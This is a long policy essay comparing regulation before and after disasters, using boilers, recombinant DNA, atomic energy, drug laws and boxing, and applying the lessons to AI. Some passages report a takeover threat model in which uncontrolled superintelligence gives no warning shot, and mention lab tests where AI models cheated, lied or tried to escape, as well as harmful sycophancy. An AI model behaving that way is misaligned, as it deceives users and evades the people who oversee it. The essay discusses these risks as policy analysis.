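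The argument resumed in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of economists and technologists signed a letter titled "We Must Act Now", mainly about AI's effect on jobs. Cochrane replied, "You have to wait and see." In *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Foundation for Economic Education, 2026), Mani Basharzad argued that governments should do nothing until there was clear evidence of widespread economic harm. Both were mostly discussing employment, where a government can watch the figures and change course, so their argument does not easily apply to a danger that might arrive all at once.

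### Steam boilers

Steam boilers are a less tidy example of learning from accidents than they seem. Explosions did not lead in simple order to engineers' investigations and then to standards and laws.

In 1824 the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, members had almost no information about boilers and little time left in the session, and the resolution died. On the view that regulation should wait until harm has been shown, that was the right result, since high-pressure engines went on to carry much of the trade on the western rivers. In the same year, craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute, which later investigated boiler explosions in the first technical inquiry funded by the federal government.

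A document in the records of the U.S. Congress lists 272 known steamboat accidents, 207 of them on the western rivers, and mentions years of petitions for action. A House committee proposed a law in 1832, but it failed. New York and Louisiana passed their own laws. By 1838, exploding steamboat engines had killed more than two thousand Americans.

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle blew up at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or disappeared. The U.S. Congress passed its first steamboat act ten weeks later. District judges were to appoint inspectors who had no stake in making steam engines. The act required inspectors only to check that boilers were safe and did not define "safe", even though senators had the Franklin Institute's findings. Judges struggled to find people who understood boilers and had no financial interest in them, and one inspector might pass a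 boiler that another would reject.

The act also made it easier to sue. Section 13 required courts to treat a burst boiler as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, so victims no longer had to prove what had gone wrong inside a wrecked boat. This should have been a strong test of whether liability could replace detailed rules. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and river traffic, found that the 1838 act did not reduce explosions.

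Congress passed a more detailed steamboat law in 1852, 33 days after the Henry Clay burned on the Hudson during a race, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. The act required inspectors to test boilers under water pressure, listed the permitted boiler materials and required licences for pilots and engineers. Explosions fell sharply at first. The same study also found that boilers had been getting steadily safer for each mile a passenger travelled, from the beginning, and suggested that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Supporters of waiting can point out that the industry was learning without much regulation. Their opponents can reply that it learned partly from public research, and that the detailed law brought a further improvement that a vague law and easier lawsuits had not.

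Decades of evidence did not guarantee the right remedy. Under the 1852 steamboat act, the Treasury introduced a patented device, the Evans safety guard, which became controversial. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats it as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service. Enforcement also failed. In 1865 the steamboat Sultana, with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 of them. In 1871 Congress set up a national inspection service with power over crowding.

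Boilers on land went unregulated for longer. No American state had a boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In March 1905 an old boiler at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. C. E. Roberts, a manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, which insured and inspected boilers, found no carelessness and blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover", according to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2015). If he was right, an inspection could not have caught the flaw and there was no negligence to sue over, but a rule on how to build boilers might still have helped.

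Manufacturers had complained of "needless government interference", but after Brockton, Massachusetts overcame their objections with ASME's help and passed an inspection act in 1907. This is the best evidence for the consent argument, because a visible disaster made it possible to pass a law that the industry had resisted. ASME published a national code of 114 pages in 1915, so the first state law came before the national engineering standard, which reverses part of the expected order.

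*Boiler Wrecks*, by Keith Lindsey, argues that companies should demonstrate safety before harm occurs. Lindsey concludes from the history of steamboats that rules should be technically detailed, be enforced by a central body, and cover how people use a technology as well as how they build it. He is more critical of the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, under which officials had to show that a product was dangerous after it was already on sale. Yet he also warns against rules based on fear of the worst imaginable outcome, and thinks that lawmakers who don't understand a technology will write rules that age badly. He shares that last worry with people who favour waiting, but he would give regulators more expertise instead of more time.

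### Who pays for the evidence

The obvious objection to waiting for evidence of harm is that the evidence consists of deaths. Steamboat passengers went on dying in the 28 years between the first debate in Congress and a law that worked. Supporters of waiting reply that caution kills people too, as Broughel argues about golden rice, and that deaths on both sides should count. That is fair, but it does not show that the deaths on the two sides are equal. In the case of boilers, it is hard to see how the burden of a water-pressure test in 1838 could have outweighed the lives lost before Congress required one in 1852.

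A better reply is that evidence can come from experiments, such as the Franklin Institute's, as well as from accidents. But this weakens the case for doing nothing, because a government may need a law to get the evidence. If legislators refuse to require disclosure until they have proof of danger, the proof becomes harder to find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument against Newsom and the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 on the ground that nobody had observed the harms it addressed.

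Ball has partly accepted this point. He opposed SB 1047, but in 2025 he supported its successor, SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks. He changed his mind because of a new model, not an accident. In the autumn of 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that much stronger systems were close. He would also act early on a threat that experts can specify well, such as the risk that quantum computers could break today's encryption. So he would wait until a danger is well understood, which may be before anyone is hurt.

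Another objection to waiting is that the first victims may never have agreed to the risk. A boxer knows that his opponent will hit him. A passenger on the steamboat Moselle chose to buy a ticket but could not inspect the boiler, and a bystander has made no choice at all. Supporters of waiting answer that an early rule also binds people who never agreed to it, including those who would have benefited from the product. Both complaints are true, but a legislature can repeal a bad rule, however slowly, while a court can only award money to a dead passenger's family.

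Liability sometimes gives a company too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The average cost to society is $100 million, so a precaution that removes the risk is worth buying for anything less. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own average loss is $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on the precaution. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Insurance doesn't solve it, because the company has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay. A government could make the cover compulsory, but that is itself a rule written before the harm, and insurers find it hard to price an event that has never happened.

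Ball accepts much of this. He joked about the idea that a terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would be legally liable, saying he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He also allows, in a passage published by his interviewer, Wiblin, that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to address them.

Broughel accepts that society might get only one chance with a risk to human survival, but he does not think prevention is always better, because a ban could hold back careful developers and leave the field to reckless ones. He compares eight combinations of how serious the risk is and how feasible a solution would be, and finds that adapting to harm as it comes is clearly better in four and prevention in none. He concludes that adapting should be the default. The count proves little, though, because it weights every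 combination equally. In the cases that worry his opponents, where the risk is existential and a remedy feasible, his own table does not clearly favor either approach.

### When waiting works

Waiting is the better policy when harms are small, frequent, visible and traceable. If each accident is small, society can recover and learn from it, and the company responsible can pay for the damage. If accidents are frequent, investigators can distinguish patterns from freak events, and insurers can set a price. The harm has to become visible quickly, before many more people are exposed. It also has to be traceable to a cause and a responsible party, or courts and legislatures won't know what to correct. A retired boxer's dementia is neither quickly visible nor traceable to one fight or promoter, so waiting would not have produced a remedy for it. Whether AI's harms meet these conditions is an empirical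 question.

Most boiler explosions met all four conditions. The case for waiting also depends on a government that acts once it has the evidence, which steamboat passengers did not have until 1852.

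## The case for regulating before the first disaster

People who want AI rules before the first disaster doubt that the worst AI accidents will be small enough or frequent enough to learn from. They make four arguments, each of which can hold even if the others fail.

### A disaster too large to recover from

Learning from an accident requires that enough people survive it and can still change course. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) gives the example of a dangerous organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month, and a new safety procedure that halves the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedure halves the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, the procedure only delays that by about a month. A partial fix therefore helps a lot against a harm that keeps recurring, but very little against one that can happen only once. Congress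 could take 28 years to write an effective steamboat law because no explosion threatened the country itself.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online material, they argue that a superintelligence outside human control would already have won, so it could not provide the warning shot that many people expect, meaning an AI incident serious enough to show a larger danger but small enough to recover from.

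They compare AI developers unfavourably with NASA. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, which was still present in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide. If they are right, developers might learn little even from a survivable accident.

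The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that AI systems will go suddenly from harmless to unbeatable. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AI systems are good at some things and poor at others, and that progress may be gradual. A system might then try something dangerous in public before it could succeed. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because it requires only a serious chance that no smaller incident comes first.

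### A warning that points to the wrong remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares think that any AI disaster people survive will probably have come from a fairly weak system, and that people may respond by fixing the wrong thing. Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could say that the real danger was misuse and that they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent one would have noticed the trick. Acting on either argument would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

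Boxing had a milder version of this problem after Duk Koo Kim's death. Shortening title fights addressed the circumstances of his death but did not remove most of the danger, because few ring deaths had followed fights of more than 12 rounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use COVID-19 as an example. Before the pandemic, some experts feared that a laboratory leak could start one, especially from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. Scientists could not agree afterwards whether a leak had started COVID-19, yet in August 2025 such research was still continuing with few limits in most of the world. The disagreement weakens the example, because a legislator could reasonably want proof that a laboratory was responsible. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the research had brought so little benefit that even a small chance of a leak justified a ban.

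An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace. Investigators might find the virus without learning whether its maker had used an AI system, especially if that person had spread questions across several companies' products.

A misdirected response to a disaster can occasionally help. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by invading Iraq, because some officials already wanted to topple its government. They concede that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already wanted one.

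### An event that people do not understand

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that their own side is relying on a future disaster to win support for it. They ask people to imagine an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has concluded that death would spare them suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One would blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while some families would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

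Even if the AI system is advanced and the correct remedy is available, people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would look like. They can also get used to warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares list laboratory tests in which AI models cheated, lied or tried to escape, and describe the public's response as a shrug. They think this was partly because the settings were contrived, so each incident could pass for a curiosity.

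Deaths in the ring only partly support the argument. Television viewers in 1982 could see what had killed Kim, but it took doctors to link a retired boxer's dementia to his fights. The argument is therefore strongest where the cause of a harm is hidden, as it often would be with AI. But it mainly supports educating the public early, which a government could do without passing a law.

### Deaths as the price of a law

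The last of the four arguments is moral. Many people predict that governments will act only after a disaster, and some hope for a small one because it would bring in the law they want. Critics of this hope object that the victims would never have agreed to die for that purpose. An official who expects deaths and could prevent them, but waits for them to change public opinion, is using the people who die as a means of persuasion.

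Biologists once openly discussed accepting some deaths. At a meeting on tumour viruses in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would use up research money and delay a cure for cancer. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he said researchers ought to accept some risk, even if five or ten people died. Black was weighing those deaths against the lives that the research might save. Waiting for a disaster before regulating AI brings only public attention, which can be gained in other ways.

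The moral argument does not settle which rule to pass, since a bad rule can also kill, as in Broughel's example of golden rice.

### Danger to the people in power

In 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that people who expect governments to wait for deaths are comparing AI with the wrong cases. Politicians could usually wait until after a nuclear accident or a terrorist attack to act, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI disaster could kill everyone, including them. He expected that once politicians understood this, they would treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. His best precedent was nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had set one off.

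One critic replied that most people's beliefs are emotional, and that people change their minds when something visceral happens but learn little from history and even less from abstract predictions. The critic suggested that a vivid scenario, a film or even a video game might change minds without a real disaster. The two agree that governments could act in time, but disagree about whether self-interest would be enough to make them.

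Some history supports the critic. Members of Congress travelled by steamboat too, and a senator, Josiah Johnston of Louisiana, died in a steamboat explosion in 1833, but Congress passed no safety law until 1838. The nuclear precedent also weakens Krueger's argument. Governments saw the danger early, and several responded by trying to build the bomb before their enemies could. A politician who fears AI might likewise decide that it is safest to have the most powerful system first.

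### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed putting the DNA into the bacteria. By 1973 biologists had a much easier way to combine genes from different species, called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop experiments that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Grace found that all scientists apparently complied.

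Nobody had shown that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone. Ordinary germs had killed laboratory workers, and *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) mentions a building at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that commemorated several scientists who had died of infections caught at work. The evidence on the virus SV40 was fairly reassuring. It had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates.

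About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) urged caution because they could not estimate the hazards. They let most of the work resume under four levels of containment, the lowest requiring laboratory coats and no eating or drinking at the bench, and the highest requiring air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. They deferred a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. The rules were to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

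Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. Most of the work no longer needed special permission. Both had helped to organise the conference, so they were judging their own decision, but Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, also call the fears of 1975 "greatly overstated" and still count the episode as a success. Grace reports that scientists disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. She adds that a scientist can think a catastrophe unlikely and still be right to prepare for it.

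Asilomar therefore cannot show that early rules prevent disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent. It is better evidence of the drawbacks of early rules. Scientists lost some months of work on the paused experiments. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry argument afterwards, with lawsuits and bills to control laboratories, but Congress passed no national law.

Berg and Singer attribute the relaxation of the guidelines to growing knowledge. *Scientific slop* (2026) instead attributes the loss of most restrictions within a decade to competitive pressure, and describes the conference as an effort by molecular biologists to keep their freedom. The two explanations are compatible, since scientists who wanted fewer rules also had good evidence that they needed fewer. Asilomar did not test whether the rules would have held if the evidence had shown more danger. Grace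 thinks it is not clear that the participants would have accepted a long halt based on a suspicion, given how much they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation.

### Atomic energy

A handful of physicists also tried restraint before any harm was done. In 1939 they asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, after the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed more than 100,000 people. The act made the American government the owner of nuclear material and gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

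The bomb had destroyed two cities, and two scientists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, had died after accidents with the same plutonium core. But no nuclear power station existed yet, so the act regulated civilian nuclear power before it had hurt anyone.

The attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed. In June 1946 the United States proposed that a world authority should own or manage dangerous nuclear facilities, after which it would give up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks broke down, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Both governments understood the danger and said they wanted disarmament, but neither trusted the other enough to go first.

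The American act also shows how hard early rules can be to correct. Its secrecy clauses cut Britain off from American atomic research, though Britain had helped develop the bomb and went on to build its own. Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954 so that private companies could run reactors. But it left one commission both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety until 1974.

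### The costs of precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the main objection to acting early. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a government may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. In its strong form, it makes whoever creates a possible risk prove that the risk is acceptable, and it requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) called this version "literally paralyzing". Both regulating and not regulating create risks, so a rule against every risky step forbids both. Banning a new medicine, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease.

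This objection defeats the strong precautionary principle when the principle is applied to every risk at once. But Sunstein never rejected precaution altogether. In *Paralyzing Principle* he accepted that it might serve as a kind of insurance and draw attention to neglected problems. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2012) he set out to rebuild the principle, starting with catastrophic risks, which are the ones that worry people who want early AI rules.

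An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, develops this reply for AI. Policymakers sometimes cannot put a probability on a danger, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If one possible outcome is a catastrophe, they can use the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of doing nothing is an irreversible disaster, and the worst result of a safety law is slower progress, the rule favours the law.

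In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein saw the appeal of that rule but warned that removing the worst case can be very expensive, create other serious risks or give up enormous benefits. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it could favour a ruinous law to prevent a very unlikely danger. It also gives no clear answer if the law itself could end in catastrophe. Some opponents of a permanent, worldwide ban on AI believe that only a totalitarian state could enforce one. If they are right, both banning and not banning AI have a terrible worst case, and policymakers have to estimate the odds of each.

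The strength of the objection depends on what the early rule requires. A worldwide halt would be a great loss if the danger proved imaginary. A duty to test systems and report dangerous results is much less of a burden, and some American states have passed laws of this kind without waiting for a disaster.

The remaining worry is that an early rule will be hard to change. NIH relaxed its laboratory guidelines for recombinant DNA as knowledge grew, but in 1995 Berg and Singer complained that plants with a precise, known genetic change still faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred plants, whose genetic changes were often unknown. They recommended guidelines that change promptly as scientists learn more. This addresses the worry only if the people who revise the rules follow the evidence, since an industry could use the same flexibility to weaken a rule that was still needed.

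## The case for preparing rules and passing them after an incident

Some people accept that early rules are guesses but don't trust legislatures to learn steadily from accidents. They think most legislatures act after a shock and adopt whatever proposal is available. They advise using the quiet years to prepare what a legislature will need in a hurry: an agency that understands the technology, evidence about its dangers, and a draft law.

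The pattern they rely on is old. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed nineteenth-century mining accidents that led to workplace safety laws and railway accidents that led to compulsory safety equipment. Boxing may be another case, if the WBC had considered its 12-round limit for years before Kim died. The AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026 could one day be passed after an incident in the same way.

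### Five conditions for a treaty

Researchers on AI governance compared the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the ozone hole and the COVID-19 pandemic to see when a shock leads to an international agreement. They concluded that governments are more likely to agree under five conditions:

- An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
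- The evidence about the cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' interests point the same way.
- Somebody has a workable remedy ready.

After Chernobyl, fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear specialists and treaty lawyers on its staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping them deal with it. Diplomats starting from nothing would probably have needed much longer; the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with a fast-track procedure.

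Rules to protect the ozone layer took longer to prepare. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs, which were widely used industrial chemicals, would damage the layer, and for a decade the industry held off regulation. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes to sell. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

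The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation and harmed no other country, so it led to no treaty. But it led the American nuclear industry to set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and reactor operators around the world did the same after Chernobyl. COVID-19 spread worldwide, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join and which has no direct means of enforcement.

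Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions were necessary, especially since Chernobyl and the ozone hole largely met all five. The researchers also picked well-known cases that people often cite in debates about AI, and they judged the conditions already knowing how each case had ended. They present the list as a rough guide, which seems right. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA still existed, yet the accident led only to a non-binding plan. This may be because the conventions of 1986 had already filled the most obvious gaps. Governments also agreed to the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without a disaster prompting them.

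The list is more useful as a guide to preparation. Before an accident, a government can set up an institution, work out remedies and make the cause easier to trace, though nobody can arrange for the accident to cross a border or for rival powers to want the same thing. National laws should also need fewer of these conditions than treaties do, since a legislature can act on harm within its own country.

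### The American drug act of 1938

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 is often cited as an example of a bill that was already pending when a disaster led to its passage. Under the 1906 law it replaced, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only against products already on sale, and only if they were adulterated or wrongly labelled. FDA's *Part II* describes an exhibition of products that were legal at the time, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". They included a worthless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that blinded a woman, and a tonic containing radium.

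In March 1933 FDA officials and a few outside lawyers began drafting a replacement. Cavers, one of the lawyers, later wrote its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted he had not read all of it. Drug makers warned that it would end Americans' right to treat themselves. Publishers feared losing advertising income, and apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to let the FDA seize a mislabelled product only once before winning in court, unless the product was imminently dangerous to health. The next year the bill died because the House would not give the FDA control of advertising.

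Hardly anyone outside the affected industries followed the bill. By Cavers's count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, and only because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

In the summer of 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill shipped 240 gallons of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" around the country. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

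Cavers, writing soon afterwards, put the deaths at 73 or more and perhaps over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) gives 105. Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Almost all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six gallons. The agency could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the drug contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to seize it.

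Within weeks Copeland introduced a separate bill to ban the sale of a new drug until the government had found it not unsafe. A fuller version went into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths.

Preparation only partly explains this success. Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, because none of them required proof of safety before sale. The drafters had left out a licensing system, which they thought politically hopeless and perhaps scientifically premature. The act's most important rule, the requirement for proof of safety, was therefore added only after the deaths. The five years of work provided a sponsor, a bill to attach the rule to, and officials who knew where the old law failed.

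The deaths did not settle the other disputes either. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had resisted stronger penalties for false claims. In June the House passed the bill with a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide, as the apple growers wanted. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, had warned that keeping the old law would be better than passing the new one with that clause. Negotiators from the two houses softened it at the last moment. Cavers also believed that some law would have passed anyway, since the companies feared that an outright victory would lose them their customers' goodwill. He had helped write the bill and admitted his bias, but he knew the negotiations well.

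In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin used the 1938 act to question the general story that tragedies produce regulation. They wrote that scholars commonly repeated this story but had almost never examined it. A disaster may cause a law to pass, but the order of events does not explain how. Carpenter's later history of the FDA helps to explain how it happened in this case. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the Reason Foundation's review of that book, newspapers at first played the deaths down as a matter of black Southerners taking a treatment for venereal disease. Wallace then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat, and FDA officials used the deaths to argue that the country needed to license new drugs.

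In an earlier poisoning, in 1930, thousands of Americans were left partly paralysed by adulterated Jamaica ginger, a medicinal extract that people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition. The victims' association claimed 30,000 members. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* reports that public policy did not change, and that two Boston sellers received fines and probation, though one later went to prison. Neighbours, and even some of the victims, blamed the drinkers. The victims of 1937 were easier to sympathise with, and by then a bill was waiting. Both differences probably mattered, but two cases aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

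### What governments do after a crisis

Congress tightened a safety standard in 1938, but governments can respond to a crisis in many other ways. In *Policy Shock* (2017), Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues collected ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance in the United States, Europe and Japan, and found that responses ranged from "cosmetically masking inaction" to stronger incentives, more transparency, reorganised agencies and stricter standards. People who want a particular safety rule may therefore get a new agency or a press release instead.

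The editors chose mostly cases in which some change had followed a crisis, so their book can't show how often a crisis leads to new rules. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, they say that mass shootings in America and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps produced no significant change. They also mention the acid rain programme of 1990, which Congress adopted without a crisis.

Their main advice is to set up permanent expert bodies that investigate accidents and recommend changes. These would help with a problem that a bill drafted in advance can't solve, which is that its drafters don't know what the accident will be. But such a body can exist for years and still be unable to do its job when the accident comes. Bennear (2014) warned that independence from industry is necessary but not sufficient. Her example was the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents.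 She quoted a complaint to a House committee that the board's chairman had driven away all the experienced investigators.

### Laws written in a hurry

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, doubts that a crisis is a good time to legislate. Her best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, weeks after the accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom became public. In a 2005 article she argued that the research available at the time gave little support to several of the act's rules on company boards and auditors. Reformers had been promoting some of those rules long before the scandals. This weakens the case for keeping drafts ready, since a draft may be available only because its supporters have wanted it for years.

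Romano later extended the argument to financial regulation in general, arguing that legislators act before anyone knows what went wrong and so choose remedies poorly suited to the problem. Bad laws are also hard to repeal in the American system.

Drug regulation offers a similar case. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress passed a pending bill from Estes Kefauver, the senator who had led the boxing hearings. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* argues that thalidomide did work, and that the FDA could already reject an unsafe drug under the 1938 act. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market. The criticism is fair to the rule on effectiveness but not to the whole law, which also stopped drugs from going on sale automatically if the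 FDA failed to object in time.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* similarly argues that Congress added animal testing in haste in 1938 and committed drug research to a method that predicts human reactions poorly. At least for the elixir, though, animal testing was a suitable remedy, because a few simple tests would have exposed the poison.

Romano proposes putting a sunset clause in every financial law that Congress passes in a crisis, so that the law would expire on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it after a review of the evidence. She would also let regulators grant exemptions to compare how firms fare under different rules.

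A sunset clause gives the industry another chance to defeat a rule once the public has lost interest. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defended crisis legislation on the ground that only a crisis lets a scattered public overcome an organised industry. A five-year clause in the 1938 act would have brought the new-drug rule up for renewal in the middle of a world war, while the drug makers were still lobbying in Washington. A deadline also does not guarantee a careful decision. Congress made most of the expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 permanent in 2006, and it let a ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. Politics influenced both decisions at least as much as any review did. A milder version of the clause would require an independent review by a fixed date but keep the law in force until the legislature changed it. That would protect a good rule better,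 though it would do less to remove a bad one.

### Radical optionality

Another way to meet Romano's objection is to prepare the government now and decide what the law says later. Winter and Bullock (2026) propose this for AI in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it proves necessary. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows which benefits and dangers it will bring. They also assume that AI's military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that governments need years to build the capacity for it. The shortage of qualified boiler inspectors in 1838 supports this last point about capacity.

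Most of the measures on their list concern information and expertise. Companies would report to government on their most advanced models and publish what they safely could, and auditors would check that they followed their own safety plans. Governments would test models themselves, pay more for experts and keep a reserve of industry specialists to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock expect this to cost companies very little. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

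They also want the law to protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have released a similar model with no warning without breaking any law.

Some of their proposals make later rules easier to change or quicker to apply. They would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition much faster than a legislature can. They also suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified thing happens. A legislature could debate such a rule calmly before the event that brings it into force. The trigger could be a test result instead of a death, which would answer much of the moral objection to waiting for victims. But someone has to guess the right trigger in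 advance, and Winter and Bullock themselves argue that governments are bad at such predictions.

"Radical" refers to the amount of spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the cost. People who would restrict AI because of a small chance of catastrophe reason in a similar way, and Winter and Bullock do not accept that reasoning as a guide to policy. They could answer that wasted money does less damage than lost innovation. That answer works if the measures are as light as they say, but reporting duties can grow.

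Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They left broader emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents, and they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. But a government that followed their advice would understand a dangerous AI system well and might still lack the legal power to stop it. It would then have to go back to the legislature, and by their count Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

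## Whether boxing's new rules made it safer

A safety rule made after a death will save few lives if most deaths happen in circumstances it doesn't cover. Boxing's best-known safety rule, the 12-round limit that followed Duk Koo Kim's death, applied only to title fights. Joseph Svinth (2000), who keeps the Velazquez collection of ring deaths, found that at least 65 of the boxers in it had died after fights that promoters advertised as championships. They made up just over 4% of the 1,465 deaths he had listed by 2007, so even a limit that made title fights perfectly safe would have prevented few ring deaths.

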